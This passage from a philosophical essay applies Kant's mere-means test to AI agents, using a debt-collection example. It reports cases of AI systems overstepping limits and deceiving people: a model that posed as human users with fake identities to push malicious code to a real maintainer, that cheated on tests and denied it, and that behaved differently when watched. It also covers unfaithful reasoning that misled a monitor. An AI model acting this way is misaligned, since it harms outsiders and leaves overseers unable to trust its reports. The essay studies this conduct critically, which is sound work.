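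Functionalists have a more demanding view, which defines a mental state by its causal role inside a system. A state would be a belief that the debtor is slow to pay if evidence of late payment produced it and if, together with the agent's goals, it produced suitable emails. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That answers someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists care about what happens between input and output. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when researchers altered that representation. The representation seems to play the causal role of a belief about the board, though it is not anything like a desire to win.

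Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, as Freire and colleagues report, that people soon lose the impression of talking to an agent when they use ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but keep it through long conversations with current models. Attah argues that language models have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they select from a rich system of possible expressions. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion and that a large range of options may not be enough for an intention. Both replies seem fair. A system can choose from many expressions without having a purpose in choosing, so the guaranteed-outcome test is better evidence of intention than fluent conversation is.

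Courts may be able to avoid this dispute. *The Phantom Agent* argues that legal intent has never been a simple report on a person's inner state, and that the law routinely infers or imputes it to allocate blame and manage risk. Kantians cannot settle the matter this way, because imputing an intention for the sake of compensation does not make it true that anyone used the debtor. But they need not insist on a hidden mental event either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers are deeply divided over whether to explain intentional action by a mental state of intending.

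Of Keshet's arguments, the one about commitment matters most for maxims. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them. Keshet argues that the model cannot reconcile these positions or treat either as binding on itself. People are often inconsistent in this way too, but they can notice it and change what they do. Whether a model can do the same depends on whether the principles it states influence its later actions, which researchers can test.

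## Evidence on the reasons that drive language models

If a language model acted on a maxim, its principle should stay much the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the wording of a question. The principle should also affect what the model does, and the model should be able to state it when asked. For Kantians, failing the last of these tests would be less damaging than failing either of the others. O'Neill holds that anyone who acts intentionally can state a maxim on reflection, but Kant thought people often misjudge their own maxims, so a false report doesn't show that there was no maxim.

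### Whether a model's preferences are stable

Most research on stability concerns preferences between outcomes rather than principles of action. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' choices across many scenarios fit a utility function. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails, because no utilities assigned to the three outcomes could produce those choices. The fit improved as models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models develop their own value systems, beyond what developers program into them.

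That study measured stated preferences, so it shows that models answer consistently, not that they act on their answers. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that leading models' answers about cultural values varied a great deal with the format of the question. The two findings are compatible, since a tendency can hold over hundreds of questions even if a change of wording can flip any single answer. However, an average tendency is not enough to predict what a model will do to one particular debtor.

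Even a perfectly coherent ranking of outcomes would not be a maxim. An honest merchant refuses to cheat a child even when somebody else will refund the child's money, and a ranking of outcomes cannot represent that refusal. Coherent preferences are therefore better evidence that a model has ends than that it has principles.

### Whether plans drive what a model writes

The clearest evidence that something inside a model drives its output comes from a very small task, completing a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, they found an internal representation of "rabbit", and the finished line ended in that word. When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line ending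 in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green".

This is better evidence than any account the model could have given of its own methods, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and watched the effect change. The planned word also behaves somewhat like an end, since the model chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. But the plan covers only one line of verse, while a principle such as "when a debtor is slow, I will invent a deadline" would have to apply across many debtors and many days.

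Researchers have not yet traced anything of that size inside a model. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined runs in which Claude models worked on a security exercise for roughly 10 to 34 hours and broke into real systems. When Anthropic studied one model's internal activity, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

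For tasks this long, researchers rely mainly on a cruder method called resampling. They cut the record of a run at some point, edit what the model has seen or written so far, and let it continue from there many times. If the edit changes how often the model then takes a certain action, the edited material was part of the cause. Resampling resembles Ward and colleagues' test of behavioural intention, except that the experimenter changes the information the model has, not the outcomes it can expect.

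### Whether a model can report its reasons

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also tested whether models report what influences them. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its stated reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint almost every time, but on most of the tasks it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

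A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing any reasoning, so it can easily leave something out of the reasoning it does write. Models need their written reasoning more on long tasks, so it may be more informative there, but it still isn't reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on computer security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

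Omissions like these might only show that a model has no access to what drives it, much as people cannot observe their own neurons. An Anthropic finding about Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in June 2026, suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In one of the security exercises, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found that when researchers later asked about possible harm, the model was more willing to admit it after being told that no outside observer would see the answer. If Mythos 5 were simply ignorant of its own reasons, its answers should not depend on who would see them.

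Anthropic had relied too much on such reports. In July 2026 it explained that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. By September it had decided that this reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The same reasoning would also have misled an automatic monitor that Anthropic tested, which accepted the claim that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that checks a debt-collection agent by reading its stated reasons could fail in the same way.

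### The pressure on a software maintainer

In August 2026 AISI reported a case that looks like a machine making Kant's false promise to a real person. AISI had been testing how well models could attack practice computer networks, and had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) says that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which a model had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places these 17 actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

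In the worst of them, the task was to retrieve data from a practice network, but the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended way in. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, which failed. It then decided it could get in through public software whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It offered the maintainer a change with harmful code hidden in it and wrote to the project posing as a human user. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model created a second false identity to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the change, and the model was still trying when it reached its text limit. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

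If a person had done this, O'Neill, Korsgaard and Kleingeld would presumably agree that the person tried to use the maintainer merely as a means. The plan needed the maintainer's approval and could get it only if the maintainer didn't know what the change was for. The false identities also rule out reading the conduct as clumsy persuasion. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the people it dealt with were "personas", characters invented for the exercise. If it believed this, it might be like Kleingeld's woman at the festival, who sits on a man she mistakes for a bag.

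### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical report. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary to avoid running out of room. The researchers took the summary from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each version, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

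With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But even with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited an attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 replays, which is alarming. The information that a stranger would be harmed had made no difference to how often it attacked, but the same information with the prohibition usually stopped it. A clerk who behaved like this would be obeying the firm and giving no weight to the debtor.

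Other models also showed a gap between answers and conduct. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Anthropic's. A Kantian should find it telling that models that did not continue the attack typically left in place whatever they had already done to the maintainer. One might expect someone who had stopped because they recognised a wrong to withdraw the harmful change, or at least to warn the maintainer.

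Anthropic replayed the same run using its own method and got a result that at first seems to conflict with AISI's. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. In replays that started once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2%, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

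Timing probably explains most of the difference, since AISI's replays began after the model had chosen its target and prepared the code. The kind of edit may also matter, because AISI added facts to a summary, while Anthropic put a moral consideration into the model's own reasoning. Either way, Benossi and Bernecker's objection left open whether anything a language model writes about right and wrong affects what it does next, and the fall from 83% to 13% shows that here it did. This makes it harder to say that such a model follows its rules blindly, although the researchers had to supply the moral consideration.

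### A bad maxim, no maxim, or a weak will

One could attribute a bad maxim to Mythos 5, perhaps "when the permitted ways of finishing a task fail, I will use anyone who can help me finish it". This would explain why its conduct was so steady under AISI's edits. It also fits a larger experiment, in which Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 varied simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. When it did not get that far, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle.

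The 13% figure counts against this reading, because an agent whose maxim was to use anyone who could help would not be deterred by believing that the person was real. We could reword the maxim to cover only simulated people, in which case the model was mistaken about a fact. Kleingeld excuses honest mistakes of this sort but not culpable ones.

Mythos 5 does badly by that standard. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer, which follows only if attacking the maintainer was the intended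 solution. Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is not a good explanation.

They call this motivated reasoning and suspect, on evidence they admit is indirect, that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks. Anthropic searched its training records and found cases of biased reasoning, but these did not become more frequent during training, and it could not identify a single cause. In the *Groundwork*, Kant described a similar human tendency to argue with the strict laws of duty until they suit our wishes better. He regarded this as a corruption of people who do recognise the law. It is less clear that a model has any wishes behind its reasoning when that reasoning drifts towards finishing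 the task.

Mythos 5 seems to have known better, so its behavior can be compared to weakness of will. Weak-willed people act against their own judgment, like a smoker who lights a cigarette while believing that they should not. Kant called this frailty, and in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he distinguished it from depravity. A frail person has adopted a good maxim but lacks the strength to keep to it, whereas a depraved person has adopted a maxim that puts something else before the moral law. If Mythos 5 was frail, it had a good maxim all along, and Powers was wrong to expect a machine to do whatever it concluded it ought to do.

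But the smoker still holds their judgment while they smoke. Mythos 5 gave its good answers when somebody stopped the task and asked, in separate runs from those in which it attacked. The runs with attacks often showed no sign of inner conflict. Depending on the model tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the attack continued contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every step in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, and its answers got worse as it went on. It said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, without good evidence. This looks more like self-deception than weakness of will, since a weak-willed person acts against a judgment they still hold.

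The remaining possibility is that the model acted on no maxim, good or bad. On this view, developers trained it to answer moral questions well and to finish long tasks, and the two kinds of training produced two sets of habits. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, Keshet would be right, at least about this model, that a language model cannot treat what it says in one conversation as binding in another.

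Two other incidents from Anthropic's September assessment count somewhat in favour of this view. An unreleased research model broke into outside systems, then realised that they were real and stopped at once, as a principled person would. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record, it carried on attacking in most of the runs, so its original decision to stop was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This at least resembles making one's use of others conditional on permission, though the result does not show that the condition was a moral principle rather than a filter, like that of the dictator who takes only volunteers.

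None of these descriptions fits Mythos 5 completely. "Weakness of will" seems the least apt, because it credits the model with a commitment that was observed only in an interview. "No maxim" is too simple if it implies that reasons never affected the model's conduct, since adding one thought changed its behavior in Anthropic's replays. The evidence best supports a strong and fairly general tendency to finish the task, which also distorted the model's reasoning about whom it was dealing with. An observer can state that tendency as a maxim, but counting attacks can't show whether the model acted on it as a principle or training merely left it disposed to behave as if it had one.

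### Why newer models attacked less

Newer Anthropic models did much better in both investigations. In Anthropic's replays of the incident, these models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 simulated exercises allow a comparison between two companies' models. The researchers also recorded each model's most common stated reasons for holding back.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main stated reason when it did not go ahead |
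|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Not allowed, or harmful |
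| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows resemble Kant's two merchants, who act alike for different reasons. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both left the outsiders' software alone, but GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. Järviniemi and colleagues expect that models of this kind might attack more often if it were easier. From its record alone, nobody could distinguish GPT-5.5 from a model that respected the people concerned.

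It is unclear whether Opus 5.5 is the honest merchant. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models improved. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, since it found that adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI thinks the newer models may simply have been better at noticing that they were being watched. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues observed that models generally held back once they suspected a test. If AISI's explanation is right, the newer models resemble the prudent merchant, who in this case charges the child a fair price because an inspector might be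 in the shop.

The opposite worry is that models that attack in a simulation might not do so in a real setting. In its September work, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Perhaps these models would have left a real maintainer alone. But Mythos 5 had also written that its maintainer was simulated when the maintainer was real, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take harmful conduct seriously even when the model says that no real person is present.

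## Applying the test to a system's policy or its objective

Engineers can write down something like each part of a maxim for a machine, with the circumstance and act in its policy and something like an end in its objective. Experiments have not settled whether a language model has a principle of its own, so a Kantian might apply the mere-means test to the policy or the objective instead.

### What a policy leaves out

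A policy is general, like a maxim. "When a debt is thirty days late, send a notice with a Friday deadline" covers every debtor, including those the system has never dealt with. But it doesn't state a purpose, and Kantians need one to apply either of Kant's formulas. Singh's program, for example, requires the speaker's goal to distinguish a lie from a joke. Whether the sender of a notice uses the debtor also depends on the notice's purpose, which might be to get the firm its money or to spare debtors the cost of a lawsuit.

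Watching a system, even for a long time, usually isn't enough to identify its purpose. Computer scientists call the task of working out a reward function from observed behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are typically many, and they always include a reward of zero for everything, since every policy then does equally well. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most clearly from worse ones, which is sensible, but it is still the researcher who makes the choice.

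Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. More observation can remove other ambiguities. If the system also sends Friday notices to debtors whom nobody could sue, a wish to spare them court costs is a poor explanation. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), someone who just wants to compute the best policy needs only a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. An engineer can therefore ignore differences that matter to a Kantian, such as the difference between Kant's two merchants as long as honesty is profitable.

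Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will do. Three of their pairs fit any policy at all. For a system that sends every slow debtor a false deadline, they would be:

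- The system has no goal, and its planner produces these notices regardless.
- The system wants to do exactly what it does, and always takes the action it wants most.
- The system wants to avoid doing what it does, and always takes the action it wants least.

Watching more debtors cannot rule out any of these pairs, because each one reproduces the whole policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that in any reasonable programming language these empty explanations are among the shortest, and they argue that a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer. A system that wants money and is good at getting it is about as simple to describe as one that wants to lose money and is perfectly bad at losing it. To choose between such explanations, an observer has to add assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly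 rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

We make such assumptions about people without noticing. Nobody thinks a successful debt collector hates money and keeps failing to avoid it. We dismiss the idea that the collector has no goal just as quickly, because we take it for granted that people have ends. Whether a machine has ends is the point in dispute, and for a hand-written billing program the first description on the list is probably right. However, the theorem covers only behaviour, and engineers can also look inside a machine, as Anthropic's researchers did with the planned rhyme.

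### The objective in training and the objective learned

An objective at least specifies something to achieve. But engineers choose it for training, and the finished system may pursue something else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues the wrong goal. The standard example is the CoinRun program, which ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found that the program became much better at pursuing the coin when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to prevent it.

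A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline program. The difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The amount of money a debt-collection system recovers could reveal just as little about what the system is pursuing.

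Langosco and colleagues also separately examined two learned parts of their program: the policy, which chose the moves, and the critic, which guided the policy's training by estimating how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A policy with the critic's goal would have stopped there, but this one went through and kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Anyone judging "the program's objective" would therefore have had to choose among the coin, which the trainers had rewarded, the wall, which the critic rated highest, and moving right, which the policy did.

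*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that if the training situations do not distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The lemma does not predict which goal the agent will acquire. Brown and Young (2026) investigated that question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Some agents had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. They tried 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs each.

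The training had not determined these choices, but they followed a consistent pattern. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent based on the agent's choices in some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Someone who knew only the last objective would therefore have misjudged what many of these agents would pursue.

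Language models differ greatly from small networks trained in mazes, but developers train them in stages too. If the same pattern holds, an early stage that rewarded truthful answers might still restrain a debt-collection agent after a later stage rewarded it for collecting money, while an early stage that rewarded persuasion might have the opposite effect.

### A hundred notices

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to send 100 notices for debts of $100 each. If the notices contain false deadlines, 60 debtors pay and the firm collects $6,000. Without the false deadlines, 50 pay and it collects $5,000. The system chooses one policy for all the debtors, and everyone who receives a false deadline counts as deceived.

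| Version of the system | Score for false deadlines | Score for honest notices | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize money | $6,000 | $5,000 | False deadlines |
| Maximize money, minus $5 per deceived debtor | $5,500 | $5,000 | False deadlines |
| Maximize money, minus $15 per deceived debtor | $4,500 | $5,000 | Honest notices |
| Maximize money, with deception excluded | Not an option | $5,000 | Honest notices |
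| Maximize money, when false deadlines collect only $4,900 | $4,900 | $5,000 | Honest notices |

The first version selects deception although its objective does not include it. Something similar can happen in training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models got better at this but also began to misdescribe products and make things up, in one case inflating the number of deaths reported in an article.

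The last three versions in the table send the same honest notices, so the debtors cannot tell them apart. On Kleingeld's account, the test is whether a system makes its use of people depend on their consent as a matter of moral principle. The version in the last row clearly does not. It has the same objective as the first and is honest only because false deadlines happen not to work. If next month's debtors frighten more easily, it will start lying without any change to its design. Kleingeld discusses a slave owner who lets his slaves rest in the hottest part of the day. He still uses them merely as means, because whether they rest remains entirely up to him.

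The $15 penalty is an improvement, since something now counts against deceiving people, but it counts only as an expense. The two policies break even at a penalty of $10, and that figure depends on how much the false deadlines collect. If they collected $7,000, they would score $7,000 − $1,500 = $5,500, and the system would deceive everyone again.

The penalty is even less effective if the system can treat debtors differently. Suppose that the 50 people who pay after an honest notice would also pay after a false one. Then ten debtors pay only if the system deceives them. If it can identify those ten, it can send them false deadlines and be honest with the other 90. It collects $6,000, loses $150 in penalties and scores $5,850, compared with $5,000 for honesty. With a $15 penalty, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to deceive only the people on whom deception works. To prevent this, the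 penalty would have to be more than $100, the full debt.

A system with deception excluded sends honest notices even when deceptive ones would bring in more money. Kleingeld says an agent who lacks consent must find acceptable means, wait or give up the end, and the system complies by giving up the extra $1,000. But a ban on deception covers only part of Kleingeld's condition, since the system could still send a widow truthful letters timed to her grief. Even a ban on every kind of use without consent would meet the condition only if the system observed it on principle, and an entry on a list of excluded options is not obviously a principle.

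### Penalties and constraints

Engineers would describe the difference between the third and fourth versions as one between a penalty and a constraint. Writing p for the penalty per deceived debtor:

Penalty: maximize money(π) − p × deceived(π)

Constraint: maximize money(π) subject to deceived(π) = 0

The constraint has the form that Kant's principle requires. In a passage Kleingeld quotes, Kant says that a rational being must serve in every maxim as "the limiting condition" of the ends we happen to choose. Limiting a pursuit is different from adding one more consideration to weigh against it.

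Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend constraints for more practical reasons. They argue that developers should not turn non-negotiable requirements into fixed penalties. A penalty does not set the level the system must reach, so engineers have to find a suitable one by trial and error. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that removed about half of a network's parameters. In another, no penalty gives the right solution, because any penalty below a certain size leaves the requirement badly broken and any larger one overshoots it. A penalty cannot overshoot when the required number of deceived debtors is zero. A high enough penalty then selects the same policy as the constraint, as long as the sums stay within the expected range.

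The point about accountability is the most relevant here. A manager who relaxes the constraint to allow five deceived debtors has to write down the number five. Lowering the penalty from $15 to $9 looks like a routine adjustment, but in the original example it makes the system deceive all 100 debtors again.

A constraint imposed in training is still not a principle in the finished system. The method Ramirez and colleagues use as an illustration usually starts with a penalty of zero, raises it while the system is breaking the constraint and lowers it when the system satisfies the constraint by a margin. This training produces a policy like any other, and they concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold on new data. A system trained to deceive nobody might learn only to avoid the word "deadline", much as the CoinRun program learned only to move to the right.

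Some language models seem to treat honesty as having a price. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas in which honesty would cost between $1,000 and $100,000, such as whether to correct a manager who praises one person for a colleague's work. When the models answered immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, but the probability tended to fall as the cost rose. Models that reasoned first were more honest. However, when another model read this reasoning with the decision removed, it recognized nearly all the honest answers but predicted deceptive ones no better than chance. The models were only recommending what to do, so the experiment does not show how they would behave if they could act themselves, for example by sending email.

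*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to the debt-collection case. The researchers tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including debt collection. They first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and scored it for deception only where it had answered correctly. They then gave the model a business reason to deny the customer that entitlement, without telling it to lie. An invented deadline could also count as a lie, although the neutral question did not test whether the model knew the deadlines. Without the business reason, the models with a reported baseline made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases. With it, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 told no lies and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly any, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the cases.

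The average rate was about the same whether the simulated customer was trusting or suspicious, so the models do not seem to have singled out the gullible the way the penalized system did with its ten debtors. A further experiment had milder results than El and Zou's: training a small model to favour the company's preferred outcome did not significantly increase its lying, though that model already lied in about half the cases.

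The researchers also told the models outright to deceive. Gemini 2.5 Flash had lied in 9% to 16% of cases when it had only the business reason, but it lied in about 87% when instructed to. GPT-5.5 still told no lies. Varying only the sums of money would have missed this difference, so a test of whether honesty is unconditional must also vary the instructions.

### A fence around the system

Suppose engineers enforce the ban with a filter, ordinary code that blocks any message containing a deadline not in the file. A Kantian can object that the filter restricts the system from outside and is not the system's own principle. The model may still tend to produce false deadlines. When the filter blocks one, the model might write, "Our lawyers review unpaid accounts on Fridays." A clerk with a principle of honesty would not send this message, which could be true even if the firm never sues over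 small debts but would frighten the debtor as much as a false deadline.

Anthropic has tried to combine the two approaches in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company says fixed rules make a model's conduct more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution includes a few "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do, and Anthropic explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will understand and ideally agree with them. A model that kept a rule because it accepted the reasons would have something closer to a principle. But the blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants these constraints mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. A rule with that purpose must also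 constrain a model that rejects the reasons for it.

One reply to the objection is that only behaviour across cases matters to the people affected. The debtor receives the same honest notice whether a filter or a principle produced it, and knowing which would not help her pay her rent. If the filter and the principle led to the same notices in every possible case, this reply would be hard to answer. Kleingeld's distinction between an outward action and the reasoning behind it allows both sides to be right, since the reply is about the action and the objection is about the reasoning.

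But the two are unlikely to agree in every case. The notice about the lawyers gets past the filter, and engineers cannot list all such notices in advance. Debtors therefore have a practical reason to want a principle, which could cover cases that nobody listed. They also have a reason to want the filter, because arguments cannot change its rule. A system that reasons can reason its way to a mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it concluded that a real software maintainer was simulated.

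A rule enforced from outside the model may or may not be the model's own. When someone blocks gambling sites on their own computer, the block expresses their principle because they chose it and would repair it. A debt-collection agent did not choose its filter, but engineers could test whether it has any restraint of its own by switching the filter off in a simulation. If the agent starts giving false deadlines again, only the filter was preventing them. If it doesn't, the model has some restraint without the filter, though the test would not show what that restraint is based on.

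### What each target detects and misses

Testing the policy can reveal deception whatever its cause, even if no objective rewarded it. It can also distinguish between some systems that currently send identical notices. If the tester raises the amount that false deadlines bring in to $7,000, the system that was honest by accident and the one with the $15 penalty both start to lie, while the one with deception excluded does not. But no tester can try every sum, and a million-dollar penalty would look the same as a ban. A policy test also does not reveal the purpose of the conduct. It might show that letters to widows cluster around anniversaries, but not whether the system is exploiting their grief.

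Examining the training objective can reveal a fault before the system sends any notices. An engineer can see that "maximize money" does not protect honesty, even when false deadlines collect only $4,900 and the policy looks blameless. But an engineer who judged by the objective alone would wrongly clear the system that was trained to deceive nobody and learned only to avoid the word "deadline". The engineer could also wrongly condemn a system whose last stage of training rewarded money but whose earlier training had left it honest.

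A system's policy and objective together have all the parts of a maxim. For the system that is honest by accident, the combination would be "when a debt is late, I will send an honest notice in order to collect the most money". This is the prudent merchant's maxim, and it can't be identified from the policy or the objective alone. But a maxim also requires that the agent act for the sake of the end, and stating the act and the end together does not show that it does. "I will run to the right in order to get the coin" would have fitted everything the CoinRun program did in training, although the program had not learned to pursue the coin.

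## Applying the test to designers and deployers

People write an AI system's objectives, choose its training data and deploy it, and people clearly have ends. A Kantian who cannot find a maxim in the debt-collection agent can therefore apply the mere-means test to the developers who trained it and the firm that deployed it. But philosophers disagree about how the rules for building a machine relate to the rules for one's own conduct.

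### Robots without duties

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued that robots should sometimes do what no person may do. Going by Sanwoolu (2025) and by The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the book in which the chapter appeared, the argument is roughly this:

1. Deontological limits, such as the ban on using people merely as means, are duties, and only moral agents have duties.
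2. Robots are not moral agents, because they lack autonomy, responsibility and the capacity for moral motivation.
3. These limits therefore do not bind robots.
4. Consequentialism, which ranks actions by their results, does not require moral agency. The right ethics for a robot is therefore consequentialist.
5. The people who build robots are moral agents, so the limits still bind them. It does not follow from step 4 that they may build such a robot.

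Critics dispute step 2. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, for example, objects that an earlier paper by Purves, Jenkins and a co-author assumed robots could only follow pre-programmed rules, and so ignored machine learning. That assumption is certainly out of date, but a program that has taught itself to win at the board game Go, The Gradient's example, hasn't shown that it appreciates moral reasons.

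Step 4 is odd, because a robot that has no duties has no duty to produce the best results either. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) consider it misleading at best to speak of what today's machines ought to do. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, meaning that one that doesn't is defective. In that sense, Francis and Karhu point out, an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever it receives a properly authorised order, even if the target is an innocent civilian. Step 4 makes more sense as a claim that people have reason to want robots that produce the best results.

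Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but argues that their designers can still apply deontology, by holding a system to Kant's universal-law test without holding it accountable. Similarly, a child may tell the truth because their parents forbid lying, long before understanding why honesty matters, and a sniffer dog that misses the drugs has failed by a clear standard, though nobody thinks it did wrong.

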